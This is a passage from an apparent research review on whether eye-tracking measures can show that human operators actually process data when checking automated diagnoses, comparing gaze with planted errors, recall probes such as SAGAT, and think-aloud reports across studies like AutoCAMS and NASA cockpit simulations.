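Time per parameter did separate the people who caught the error from those who followed it. While the aid was right, the two groups spent about the same time on each parameter they opened. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error spent longer on each parameter, while those who followed it spent about as long as before.

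People may have looked longer because they had already caught the error, which fits the result at least as well as the idea that looking longer helped them catch it. Someone who notices that a reading contradicts the diagnosis has a reason to keep studying it. They must also work out what the fault really is, which the people who accepted the diagnosis never had to do. Manzey and colleagues interpret the extra time as a response to noticing the conflict. To find out whether dwell time predicts detection, a researcher would have to measure the first look at the contradictory reading, and even the later part of that look may come after the person has noticed the conflict.

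### Noticing the error and following it anyway

The 11 participants may have understood the readings but decided to trust the aid. If so, they processed the data, and their errors would not be evidence against the gaze measure. In Mosier and Skitka's account of automation bias, people may discount contrary information as well as fail to look for it.

Manzey and colleagues give three reasons to think most of the 11 did not notice the contradiction. Participants who followed the error showed no sign of the slowing one might expect from someone weighing conflicting evidence. They were well trained, so they should have known what the readings meant. The readings also unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis.

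The point about training is reasonably convincing, since the control group had the same training and nearly all of them found the fault. The point about time is weaker, because a person who trusts the aid a great deal might dismiss a strange reading in a moment and leave the same record as someone who never took it in. The comparison also covers all 18 people who followed the error, including the 7 who had not opened everything, so it does not show how the other 11 behaved. Manzey and colleagues did not regard the evidence as conclusive, and in their second experiment they stopped the simulation straight after the decision to ask participants what they had seen.

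People can look at a problem, see it and fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a set of test-track experiments with 106 drivers, people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. The paper attributes this to drivers' mistaken expectations of the automation, which kept them from understanding that they had to act. Scoring detection by braking or steering would have grouped these drivers with people who never saw the object.

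A 2007 cockpit experiment by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens raises the same difficulty with a small printed label. They put a Boeing 747-400 simulator into an autopilot mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent when it should. Mumaw and Billman report that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was in place, and that 9 of the other 16 fixated the label for the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised, so it is unlikely that they had noticed the problem and chosen to trust the automation. But they could have been surprised either because they didn't register the label or because they read it without knowing what the mode does.

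Some researchers deal with this by defining the category of fixated but missed changes broadly. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) had 51 students defend a ship in a radar simulation, in which an aircraft sometimes changed from harmless to threatening. Participants had to act on the change but did not have to report it. The researchers sorted missed changes by whether participants had fixated them. Half the students had a table of recent changes to help them notice changes, and it increased the share of changes that participants fixated and still missed. The researchers attribute such misses to a shortage of attention, but they explicitly include failures to remember the earlier state, to understand the change and to decide what to do about it. This broad definition makes the count defensible, but the count no longer measures how often people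 fixate a change without perceiving it.

A few precautions narrow the possible explanations when a participant follows a planted error. A knowledge test before the session screens out people who would not understand the contradiction. Rewarding accuracy discourages participants from deferring to an aid that seems wrong. The researcher can also offer a response between accepting and rejecting, such as asking for a second opinion, or have participants rate their confidence, so that someone who noticed the conflict but did not dare overrule the aid can show it. A participant who follows the error with full confidence may still have seen the reading and dismissed it, so detection results alone cannot show that they failed to process it, however well the experimenter designs the error.

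### Where gaze does predict detection

Other studies have found that people who catch automation failures move their eyes differently from people who miss them. In the largest, *What the eyes reveal*, Bruder and Hasse (2020) recorded the eye movements of 101 people monitoring an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. They could predict about 75.6% of detections from the eye movements. When participants caught a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, particularly just before and during the failure.

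An accuracy figure like 75.6% should be reported with the base rate, which is the share of failures that participants catch. If they catch 70%, always predicting "detected" will be right 70% of the time without any eye data, so 75.6% would be a small improvement. If they catch half, it would be a large one. A validation study should report how often the gaze measure correctly predicted detection and how often it predicted detection for failures that people missed.

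The timing of looks also matters, because extra looking during a failure may result from having noticed it, as in the AutoCAMS experiment. Extra looking just before a failure can't result from noticing it, so it is better evidence that looking in the right place helps people catch errors. The two periods may also call for different measures. In *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, Hasse and Bruder compared the number of fixations, gaze duration, average fixation duration and time to the first fixation, and found that the measures relevant to detection changed with the time window around the failure. Pooling the minutes before and after a failure could hide these differences.

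In the near-perfect automation experiment, participants watched three automated search feeds. The automation made one miss, which 34% of participants caught, and one false alarm, which 67% caught. Those who detected the failures spent longer looking at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it more often. Foroughi and colleagues also found a more complex scan pattern among people who caught the false alarm, but they measured it over the two minutes centred on the failure. The second minute came after the failure, when people who had noticed a problem were probably looking around for an explanation.

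One way to avoid mixing up cause and effect is to measure gaze only before the event. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to monitor an autopilot and judge whether each change it made followed a rule. They took their eye measures from the four seconds before each change, when there was nothing yet to detect. Features of the eye movements predicted response times better than chance. This shows that gaze can indicate how ready someone is to respond, but not that it predicts whether the response will be correct.

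These results are compatible with the 11 complete checks that ended in error. Gaze can predict detection simply because some people never look at the right place and so seldom catch the error. This can easily happen in a system with several displays, and gaze measures will detect it. In AutoCAMS, an alarm and a diagnosis signalled when participants should check, and while the aid was right they opened 93.5% of the necessary information on average. Since hardly anyone failed to look, differences in looking could not explain much of the difference in detection.

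A figure such as 75.6% therefore can't be applied to a task in which nearly everyone opens the data. The more demanding test includes only people who fixated the contradictory reading and checks whether any feature of gaze distinguishes those who caught the error from those who didn't. Research on inattentional blindness is discouraging. Kennedy cites four studies, including Memmert's, in which people who noticed an unexpected object had not fixated it for reliably longer than people who missed it. However, those objects were irrelevant to the task, unlike a reading that someone has gone to check.

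### Traffic on the navigation display

Manzey and colleagues suspected that people supervising automation can look at a display without attending to it. They cite a 1997 conference paper in which Jacqueline Duley, Stephen Westerman, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman suggested the same thing after finding a similar effect in a supervisory task with an automated aid. Duley and her co-workers were studying superimposed displays, in which one task's display lies on top of another's. Superimposing displays helps test this idea, because if people miss a fault on a gauge that lies across the display they are working on, they can't have missed it because they were looking at the other side of the console. It doesn't establish that they fixated the gauge, though, since two things can share a small part of the screen and still be too far apart to read in one look.

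The same gap between a region and an object inside it affects the best-known aviation result of this kind. In 2013, ten airline crews flew more than 230 approaches to Memphis in a NASA simulator. On 27 of these flights, another aircraft converged on their path and came too close. The crews could see it on the navigation display, a map that shows the route and surrounding traffic. Dill and Young counted a conflict as noticed if either pilot mentioned it. On 13 of the 27 flights, neither pilot mentioned it in time, and on 6 of those 13, neither ever did. Dill and Young called all 13 cases apparent inattentional blindness.

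The automation gave the crews speed cues for following a different aircraft and raised no alert about the intruder. None of the information it gave was false, so the crews' silence is closer to an omission error than to following a wrong recommendation. The study also had no control group to show how easily a crew looking for the intruder could have found it.

In the 30 seconds after each conflict began, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the navigation display for about 27% of the time, or 8 seconds. An average look lasted between 3.5 and 4 seconds, so this was about two looks. Use of the display hardly changed from the rest of the flight. Dill and Young conclude that the crews were observing the display, and that their looks were long enough to find the intruder, but that they did not notice it.

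The data do not fully support that conclusion. Dill and Young report these averages for flights with converging traffic in general, not just for the 13 missed conflicts, so the averages include crews who saw the intruder. More importantly, the area of interest was the whole navigation display, so crews may have been looking at the route or at the aircraft they were supposed to follow. Dill and Young list this as one of five possible explanations. The others are that the display presented the conflict badly, that the looks were too short, that the crews lacked training in reading the display, and that they took the intruder for a quirk of the simulation. They give reasons for setting aside only the explanation that the looks were too short.

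The miss rate also varied widely between scenarios. In one, an aircraft on a parallel approach broke off its landing, turned the wrong way and passed directly in front of the crew's aircraft, and 6 of 7 crews said nothing. In another, an aircraft converged early because its crew had entered the wrong runway, and 9 of 10 crews spoke up. In the third, the intruder drifted slowly towards the wrong runway, and 5 of 11 crews said nothing until they could see it on the ground. Dill and Young suggest that crews may have accepted some of these situations as normal. Crews also have less time to find a conflict on a map when it develops fast.

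These counts come from a flight-by-flight list of 28 flights, 12 of them with silent crews, so the headline figure of 13 in 27 depends on how one classifies a borderline case or two. The list also records that one of the silent crews decided it was safe to land, which they could hardly have done without knowing about the traffic. Evidently, a crew's silence did not always mean that they had missed it.

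In the study, crews often looked at the navigation display during a conflict, but many did not mention the conflict. To show that they looked at the intruder itself and failed to see it, a researcher would need an area of interest that followed its symbol across the map, an eye tracker accurate enough to separate that symbol from its neighbours, and a record of detection that did not depend on the pilots thinking aloud.

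## Testing gaze against recall probes

A planted error shows what a person decided, but not what they knew at the time. A recall probe, a question about what the raw data showed, can help reveal this. For example, a researcher could blank the screens at the chemical plant just as the operator closes the valve, then ask what the flow reading was. The flow was normal, and a leak would have lowered it.

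| Operator's answer | Most likely explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Took in the reading, then discounted it or did not realise that it ruled out a leak | Guessed, because the flow is usually normal |
| Low | Did not take in the reading, and inferred it from the diagnosis | Misread it, or remembered it wrongly after accepting the diagnosis |
| Doesn't know | Did not take in the reading | Took it in and forgot it |

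If the operator answers "normal", the researcher can ask what the flow would be if there were a leak. An operator who knows it would be low had the information to reject the leak diagnosis and probably discounted that information.

### Recall after a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues used this kind of probe in their second AutoCAMS experiment because the first had not explained why people opened all the necessary readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. The 88 engineering students worked with the most automated version of the aid, and every session ended with a wrong diagnosis from it. The experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks but stopped the session after one or four, so nobody could tell that the end was near.

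The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected this last diagnosis. The participant then answered a questionnaire about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which parameters they had opened to check it, and what the critical relations between those parameters were.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey set out three categories of commission error in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment. In an incomplete check, participants did not open everything necessary. In a complete check without awareness, they opened everything necessary but could not report what they had seen. In discounting, they could report the contradictory information but had followed the aid anyway.

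Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had made an incomplete check. The other five had opened everything they needed, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two parameters, despite having opened both according to the log. The fifth reported all the contradictory information correctly but could give no clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 participants who caught the error, only 4 could not recall all the necessary parameters they had checked.

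These results suggest that discounting was rare, and that most complete checks that ended in error involved little or no processing of the contradictory values. But there were only five such checks, so one or two different answers would have changed this conclusion. As in the first experiment, some of the four may also have opened a value without looking at it.

The three participants who reported a standard flow gave the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. They may have failed to take in the reading and later inferred it from the diagnosis. They may have misread it because they expected it to be standard. Or they may have read it correctly but misremembered it after committing to the diagnosis. Their answers count against deliberate discounting, since someone who had just decided to overrule a low reading would probably remember that it was low.

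The 77 who caught the error are an imperfect comparison group because they had found a contradiction, which is memorable, and anyone who had worked out the real fault could infer the readings from it. People who had just checked a correct diagnosis would be a better comparison. If many of them couldn't report the readings either, four failures out of five would be unremarkable. A researcher could test this by stopping the simulation after a correct diagnosis for some participants.

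When the aid's diagnosis is correct, a participant who remembers only the diagnosis can infer the readings from it and appear to recall them. The same inference produces a wrong answer when the diagnosis is wrong, so a correct answer is then much better evidence that the participant took in the data. After a correct diagnosis, the researcher should therefore ask about details that the diagnosis does not determine, such as whether a tank was nearly full or half empty.

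### Choosing the question

The best-known recall probe for people who supervise displays is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. She defined situation awareness as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. In SAGAT, the researcher freezes the simulation, blanks the screens, asks about the situation and scores the answers against its true state. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) found 1,850 papers that mentioned SAGAT, compared with 708 for the next most common technique they searched for.

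SAGAT questions can take many forms. In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) asked forecasters to recall specific values and to click on the parts of a blank map that were at risk of flooding. The value questions mostly test awareness. The map questions also test understanding, because forecasters must combine several sources of information to answer them.

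Blanking the screens stops people from looking up the answer. The alternative is to ask questions while the task continues and the display stays visible. The Situation Present Assessment Method does this and measures how quickly people answer, on the theory that they will respond sooner if they already know the answer or where to find it. This relies less on memory, but it is awkward for testing gaze measures because the question can make people look at the reading, and a quick answer may then reflect a glance made after the question.

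The researcher must also choose between free recall ("What was the flow?") and recognition ("Was the flow low, normal or high?"). Endsley argued that multiple-choice questions make it easier for participants to retrieve what they know. They also make guessing easier. If a share *p* of participants answer correctly and a share *g* would have done so by guessing alone, the estimated share who knew the answer is (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). With three equally likely options and 60% correct answers, this is 40%.

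The options are rarely equally likely, because people know which values are usual and which fit the diagnosis. The researcher can measure *g* by asking the same questions of trained people who have seen the diagnosis but not the readings. The formula also assumes that everyone either knows the answer or guesses, so it gives only a rough estimate when people have partial information.

Asking whether someone saw a reading is easier than asking for its value, but a person who only glanced at it can truthfully say yes. Asking how two values relate comes closest to testing verification. Even then, a participant who remembers both values may not compare them until asked, after the decision.

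### Delay and expecting to be asked

People can forget information while they are answering. De Winter and colleagues cite work by Leo Gugerty in which participants forgot the positions of some moving cars during the 14 seconds it took to report them all. Endsley, however, found that the length of the delay had only a minor effect on SAGAT scores. The results may differ partly because an operator who understands a situation can remember it as a whole, while the positions of several moving cars are harder to connect.

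Delay could have mattered in AutoCAMS even though the questions came straight after the decision. In the first experiment, participants with the same version of the aid took an average of about 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, so they could have opened an early reading around 20 seconds before the simulation stopped. If the questionnaire followed the order in Manzey and colleagues' description, the aid's diagnosis also came up before the readings. This would have reminded participants of the wrong diagnosis just before they had to recall the evidence against it. Asking for the contradictory value first would avoid both problems.

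AutoCAMS also offers a way to measure forgetting. One of its extra tasks is to enter the carbon dioxide level, and anyone who does so correctly must have read it. If a participant can recall that level but not a flow reading they opened more recently, forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the missing flow reading. However, typing the carbon dioxide level probably makes it easier to remember.

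Someone who expects a question about the flow will look at it more and rehearse the value, so gaze and recall will agree better than they would in ordinary work. This is a drawback in a test of gaze, although Endsley counted it in SAGAT's favour that participants who know they will be questioned are likely to memorise more. A single unannounced probe at the end of the session avoids the problem but, like a first planted error, gives only one result per person.

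### Forgetting and failing to see

A person who can't recall a reading may have seen it and forgotten it. The same may be true of the drivers who failed to report a motorcycle. The experiment with the black letter E described earlier made forgetting a less likely explanation, because the questions came as soon as the letter had gone. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, also ran a stricter version in which people could respond while the object was still on the screen.

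Participants counted how often white shapes crossed a line while a coloured cross or letter E moved across the same display. The researchers kept 100 people who had missed this object the first time and told them to press a key immediately if they saw anything different or unexpected. The same object appeared twice more. Then an object with a new shape, colour and direction of movement crossed the screen for five seconds, and 13 of the 100 missed it. In a control group of another 100 people, the familiar object returned instead, and 4 missed it.

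Some participants did not press the key when the familiar object came back, perhaps because they no longer considered it unexpected. Among those who used the key at least once, 12% missed the new object and 1% missed the familiar one. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these misses, because participants could have responded at any point during the five seconds. However, the combined 13% is not a general rate of failing to see, because everyone in the experiment had already missed one object.

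The difference between the groups also shows how expectations affect what people notice. Participants were looking for something unusual, but many probably expected the object they had seen before. A wrong diagnosis similarly leads an operator to expect a particular reading. The analogy is loose, because the operator knows where the reading is and has chosen to look at it.

Ward and Scholl show that people can fail to report something because they never perceived it. They don't show how often this explains a failed recall probe in a control room, where the person may have looked at the value for half a second and then done several other things. If the question comes soon after the look, and the same person can recall other values they are known to have read, a failed probe is better evidence that they didn't process the value.

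### Partial information

People who say they didn't see something may still have taken in some of its features. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on the left or right of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told these 107 about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% answered correctly.

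The guessing formula predicts this result if 27% of the 107 knew where the line was and the rest guessed, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 46%. Nearly everyone may instead have had a little information. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. When the unexpected object moved across the screen for five seconds, those who denied noticing it did better than chance at identifying its colour and shape, but not which side it had been on.

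Nartker and colleagues also asked the usual question of some participants who had been shown no extra object. In the last experiment, 7% of them said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those shown one. Under a standard model of such decisions, people who could tell the difference equally well but had no preference for either answer would have said yes about 16% and 84% of the time. Participants therefore leaned towards saying no, perhaps because they were unsure whether what they saw counted as unusual.

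A researcher who asks only "Did you notice that the flow was normal?" will probably miss some people who had relevant information. Making everyone choose between possible values will find more of them if the sample is large enough to separate weak knowledge from guessing, but it will not reliably classify individuals. Nartker and colleagues point out that a person can answer wrongly because they forgot, pressed the wrong button or took in a different feature from the one asked about. The same caution applies to the four AutoCAMS participants who misreported what they had opened.

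These findings cast more doubt on the claim that someone saw nothing than on the claim that they did not verify. A faint impression that raises a forced guess from 50% to 64% correct would rarely give an operator reason to overrule an alarm system. Nartker and colleagues think their participants were probably aware of the objects to some degree, but accept that the information may have been unconscious. A validation study can leave that question open, because it only has to establish whether the person could use the reading.

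### Whether gaze is the better measure

De Winter and colleagues argue that eye movements can be a better measure of situation awareness than freeze probes. They object that the probes interrupt the task, rely on memory and sample awareness at only a few moments. They add that skilled people may act on information they can't put into words, and that people need not memorise what a display will show them again. They cite a study of planning teams in which SAGAT scores fell as the teams gained richer ways to communicate, apparently because the equipment held more of the information.

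Some of these objections don't matter when a researcher is testing a gaze measure on a single check. Interrupting the task does no harm if the session ends there, and probing one moment is enough if the researcher cares about only one decision. But an operator who knows that a reading is a click away has little reason to remember it after using it, so a failed recall probe doesn't necessarily mean that the operator failed to check the reading.

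De Winter and colleagues compared the two methods by having 86 students watch seven 90-second videos of six moving dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew where the pointers had been. The gaze score was the share of crossings for which a student fixated the dial within half a second of the crossing. The recall score was the share of dials for which they drew the pointer on the correct side of the threshold.

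Students with higher gaze scores detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between recall and detection was only 0.20. For individual crossings, the correlation between fixating the dial and pressing the key was 0.31.

| | Dial fixated | Dial not fixated |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossings | 34,284 | 18,343 |
| Key pressed in time | 60.8% | 28.4% |
| Key not pressed in time | 39.2% | 71.6% |

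People who looked at the right dials more often also did better overall (0.78). The comparison that gave 0.31 is more relevant to judging whether a particular look led to processing. Students did not press the key in time for 39% of the crossings where they fixated the dial. Some of these were probably late responses, and in others the student's gaze may have reached the dial just after the crossing. The 28% without a fixation may include crossings seen in peripheral vision, but also lucky matches, because there was roughly one crossing a second and a press meant for one dial could count for another.

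The recall test was also a weak measure to compare gaze against. Students scored 57.7% on average, when guessing would have given them 50%. Corrected for guessing, this means they knew the position of about 15% of the pointers, or roughly one dial in six. They may have remembered only the dial they were looking at when the screen went blank.

Chance could explain most of the differences between students' recall scores. If every student's chance of being right on each of the 42 dials had been 57.7%, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, compared with the actual 8.6. A score with so much chance variation can't correlate strongly with anything. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task, such as running a nuclear power plant.

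The task also favoured gaze measures, because a student who saw a pointer cross the line had only to press a key, whereas an operator verifying a diagnosis has to work out what the reading implies. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that people can look without seeing, and call for more research on gaze measures in complex supervisory tasks.

Argyle and colleagues compared gaze with recall directly in more realistic work. Eighteen professional forecasters studied real flash floods on a display with four map panels, then answered questions from memory. A statistical model with two gaze measures and the flood scenario explained about 28% of the variation in recall scores. The average score was about 0.34, and an extra 30 seconds spent looking at a map of rainfall rarity was associated with a score about 0.06 higher. The number of fixations on the radar map was not reliably related to recall.

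Gaze alone would have explained less than 28%, because scores also differed between scenarios. The researchers chose the predictors from a larger set using the same data, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The areas of interest were whole panels and the score combined many questions, so the result doesn't show whether a forecaster who fixated a particular value could recall it.

In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, Schwerd and Schulte assume that a pilot believes an instrument still shows the value it had when the pilot last fixated it. If the speed was 300 knots at the last fixation and has since risen to 400, their cockpit system estimates that the pilot still believes it is 300, and issues an alert if the gap persists. In a simulator study with ten pilots, this estimate correlated strongly with how well they flew, but a recall probe could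 test the assumption more directly.

To test the assumption, a researcher could freeze the simulator before the alert and ask the pilot for the speed. An answer near 300 would suggest that the pilot had taken in the value at the last fixation. An answer near 400 would suggest that they had noticed the change another way, perhaps from the corner of the eye. A pilot who gave some other speed or didn't know may not have processed the value at the last fixation, or may have forgotten it. Over many freezes, the share of answers that matched the last fixated value would show how often pilots could report the value they last looked at.

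## Testing gaze against think-aloud and other verbal reports

A recall probe can establish that the operator at the chemical plant knew the flow was normal, but not why they opened the flow page or what they made of the reading. If they noticed that normal flow ruled out a leak, they may have had a reason to believe the computer anyway, such as a flow meter that had stuck before. Gaze can't show this either, but the operator may be able to explain it. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* makes a similar point about reading, that a run of fixations does not by itself show whether someone was summarising or comparing.

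### Kinds of verbal report

In a think-aloud, a participant says whatever is going through their mind, or describes afterwards what was. Researchers also use interviews and ratings.

| Method | What the operator does | Main weakness for testing gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent think-aloud | Speaks their thoughts while checking the diagnosis | Speaking can change the check and the eye movements |
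| Retrospective think-aloud | Describes afterwards, from memory, what they were thinking | They may forget or reconstruct |
| Cued retrospective think-aloud | Does the same while watching a recording, sometimes with a marker that shows where they looked | The recording can supply the answer |
| Interview | Answers questions such as "Why did you accept the diagnosis?" | Questions can suggest answers and invite justification |
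| Self-rating | Rates, for example, how thoroughly they checked | One number doesn't show which readings they checked |

Self-ratings are the easiest verbal reports to collect, but they are the furthest removed from any particular check. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges and a map with an aid that occasionally gave wrong instructions. Afterwards, every student who had used the aid said, correctly, that the gauges were always accurate. On average, they thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time; the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that they were slightly too wary of the aid.

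### What people can say about their own thinking

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the main defence of verbal reports in 1980. They distinguished three levels of speech, which Hertzum (2024) describes in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*. At the first level, people say something already in their mind as words, such as "flow forty-one". At the second, they put into words something they are attending to in another form, such as the shape of a trend line. At the third, they say something they would not otherwise have been thinking about, such as their reason for opening the page. Ericsson and Simon held that the first two levels may slow people down but leave the course of their thoughts unchanged. The third brings in new thoughts, which can change what the person does next.

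They were more cautious about reports given afterwards, because people forget and fabricate, especially after long and complicated tasks. Reports on a single check of a diagnosis should be less affected, since the check may last only about 20 seconds.

Three years earlier, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued that people have little or no access to the causes of their own judgements. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the far-right pair and 12% the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason tend to produce a plausible one, often the one an onlooker would give.

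For someone studying verification, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know what they were attending to, and mainly doubted that they know why they judged as they did. An operator who says "The flow was forty-one" is reporting what they attended to, and a researcher can compare that report with the display log. If the operator says "I went with the computer because that meter sticks," they are also explaining their judgment. That statement is fair evidence that they noticed a conflict, provided nobody had yet told them the diagnosis was wrong, but weaker evidence that the meter was their real reason.

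### Whether thinking aloud changes the check

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. Performance improved when researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts. Both kinds of instruction tended to make people slower. Asking for explanations during a planted-error test may therefore help participants catch the error.

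An average effect close to zero can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no reliable difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual puzzles, or to average accuracy across all four tasks. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each comparison involved only six students per condition, though each student solved 45 problems.

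The pattern did not match Ericsson and Simon's theory, which gave no reason to expect a change in the gambles and some reason to expect one in the visual puzzles. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend using a silent control group to test whether thinking aloud changes how people do a particular task. That advice suits verification, which involves reading numbers and holding several of them in mind.

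Thinking aloud may change eye movements even when it doesn't change performance. In *Impact of Think-Aloud on Eye-Tracking*, Prokop, Pilař and Tichá (2020) had managers play a business simulation. Fourteen thought aloud as they played, and 17 played in silence and described their decisions after each round. The groups did about equally well. But when deciding what to sell, the managers who thought aloud made more fixations, which were shorter on average. They also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the three parts of the screen that mattered for the decision.

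Prokop and colleagues suspect that these managers sometimes looked back at figures they had already used, or let their eyes rest anywhere while they concentrated on speaking. In a validation study, such fixations could raise coverage or total dwell time even though the participant was only describing an earlier check.

Recording gaze in silence and collecting the report afterwards avoids this problem, but participants who expect to report may still behave differently. Russo and colleagues found some changes in accuracy even when students worked silently and reported after each problem. Hertzum cites another study in which people who reported after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than those who reported once at the end. A single unannounced report straight after the planted error avoids both effects.

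### Speech that the task already requires

Some jobs already involve talking, so researchers can analyse what people say without giving them an extra task. Bruder, Barzantny and Schulze-Kissing (2018), in *Eye movements and verbal communication as indicators for the detection of system failures*, studied 21 teams of three people who supervised a simulated production system. Each member watched 9 of the 27 production gauges and had four seconds to report one that left its normal range. A combination of readings gave advance warning of a failure, but it was spread across all three members' gauges, so the team could anticipate the failure only by sharing their readings.

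The researchers divided the period leading up to and including each failure into four phases. For each phase, they calculated the share of a member's fixations that fell on the relevant gauges. They also scored, from 0 to 1, whether the member had correctly passed on the information the others needed.

| Phase | Relevant fixations, failure detected | Relevant fixations, failure missed | Communication, failure detected | Communication, failure missed |
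|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Verification | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Anticipation | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Gaze differed reliably between detected and missed failures only in the anticipation phase, while communication differed in the first three phases. Bruder and colleagues conclude that communication was more closely related to detection than eye movements were.

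This does not make speech a better measure of processing in general. The task required members to share information, so communication helped cause detection as well as reflecting what people knew. The task also included no recommendation for them to check. But someone who tells a colleague the correct value of a gauge has almost certainly read it, which a fixation on the gauge can't establish. Where operators routinely call out readings to each other, a researcher can use those calls as a criterion for awareness without changing the work.

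### Retrospective reports and eye movements

Eye movements offer a partial test of whether people describe a task accurately afterwards. The best-known test comes from *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method as Measured by Eye Tracking* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2006). Participants carried out simple and complex tasks on a software interface, then watched a recording of the screen that included their clicks and described what they had been doing.

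Hertzum reports an 88% overlap between the screen elements that participants mentioned and those they had fixated. Another 9% were misstatements, in which participants mentioned elements in a different order from their fixations, and the remaining 3% were fabrications, in which they mentioned something they had not fixated. But according to *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, participants did not mention 47% of what they had looked at.

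Under these conditions, people who say they looked at a reading probably did, but they may well have looked at others they don't mention. Task complexity did not affect the accuracy of the reports. However, Guan and colleagues found that struggling participants gave sparse and abstract accounts, so verbal reports may be least informative about checks that went badly.

Prokop and colleagues applied a similar test to the selling decisions in their simulation. Managers failed to mention 10.4% of the relevant areas when they thought aloud and 27.2% when they reported after the round. Nobody in either group described an area they had not looked at. But managers skipped an area only eight times, four in each group, which is too few to estimate how often people claim to have checked data they skipped.

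Asking people directly what they noticed is riskier than relying on reports they volunteer. *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* describes an experiment in which 40 people saw the homepages of 20 well-known websites for seven seconds each. After each page, they said whether they had noticed two outlined elements. Half of them were not eye-tracked and were not told about a tracker. The other half sat at an eye tracker and answered "definitely did notice" for 48% of the elements. In about 10% of cases, they gave this answer about an element they had not fixated, so roughly a fifth of their "definitely did notice" answers were about elements they had not fixated.

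Peripheral vision could explain some of these claims, but not those in a second test. For seven elements, the researchers had secretly put something new in the outlined area after the page disappeared. In 27% of cases, participants said they had definitely noticed the new element, which had not been on the page. A separate group of 40 instead rated how long they had looked, and they reported a long look at such an element in only 9% of answers. A validation study can likewise ask about a reading that was never on the display. False claims to have checked it give a rough idea of how far to trust participants' other claims.

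### Gaze replay as a cue

Guan and colleagues used gaze to validate verbal reports, so it would be circular to cite their result as grounds for using reports to validate gaze. Their comparison supports only reports that a person looked at something, which an eye tracker already records. It does not show that people accurately report what a reading was or whether they compared it with the diagnosis. Reports of this kind could add to the gaze record, but they need separate support from the display log, a recall probe or the person's decision.

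The problem is worse when the recording includes a moving marker that shows where the participant looked. An operator who sees the marker land on the flow reading can say "there I checked the flow" without remembering anything. Such a report will agree with the gaze record because the operator based it on that record.

People can evidently interpret a gaze marker in this way. Van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2017) asked participants to look at a picture under different instructions and later showed them recordings of eye movements. Participants could tell which instruction a recording reflected, both for their own eye movements and for someone else's. They could tell their own eye movements from another person's better than chance only when the display was dynamic. An operator could therefore give a sensible account of a gaze replay by working out what a person with those eye movements was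 probably doing.

Researchers who test software have good reasons to use gaze replay. Hyrskykari, Ovaska and colleagues (2008), in *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, found that it produced more speech than concurrent think-aloud, and more comments about thinking as opposed to clicking. Hertzum cites one study in which the gaze marker helped people recall details of their behaviour, and another in which it made no difference to the number or type of problems found. Hyrskykari and colleagues do not consider the accuracy of reports an issue in their study, because the replay aids recall. That is too optimistic for verification, because a replay can help people to reconstruct as well as remember, and both produce longer reports.

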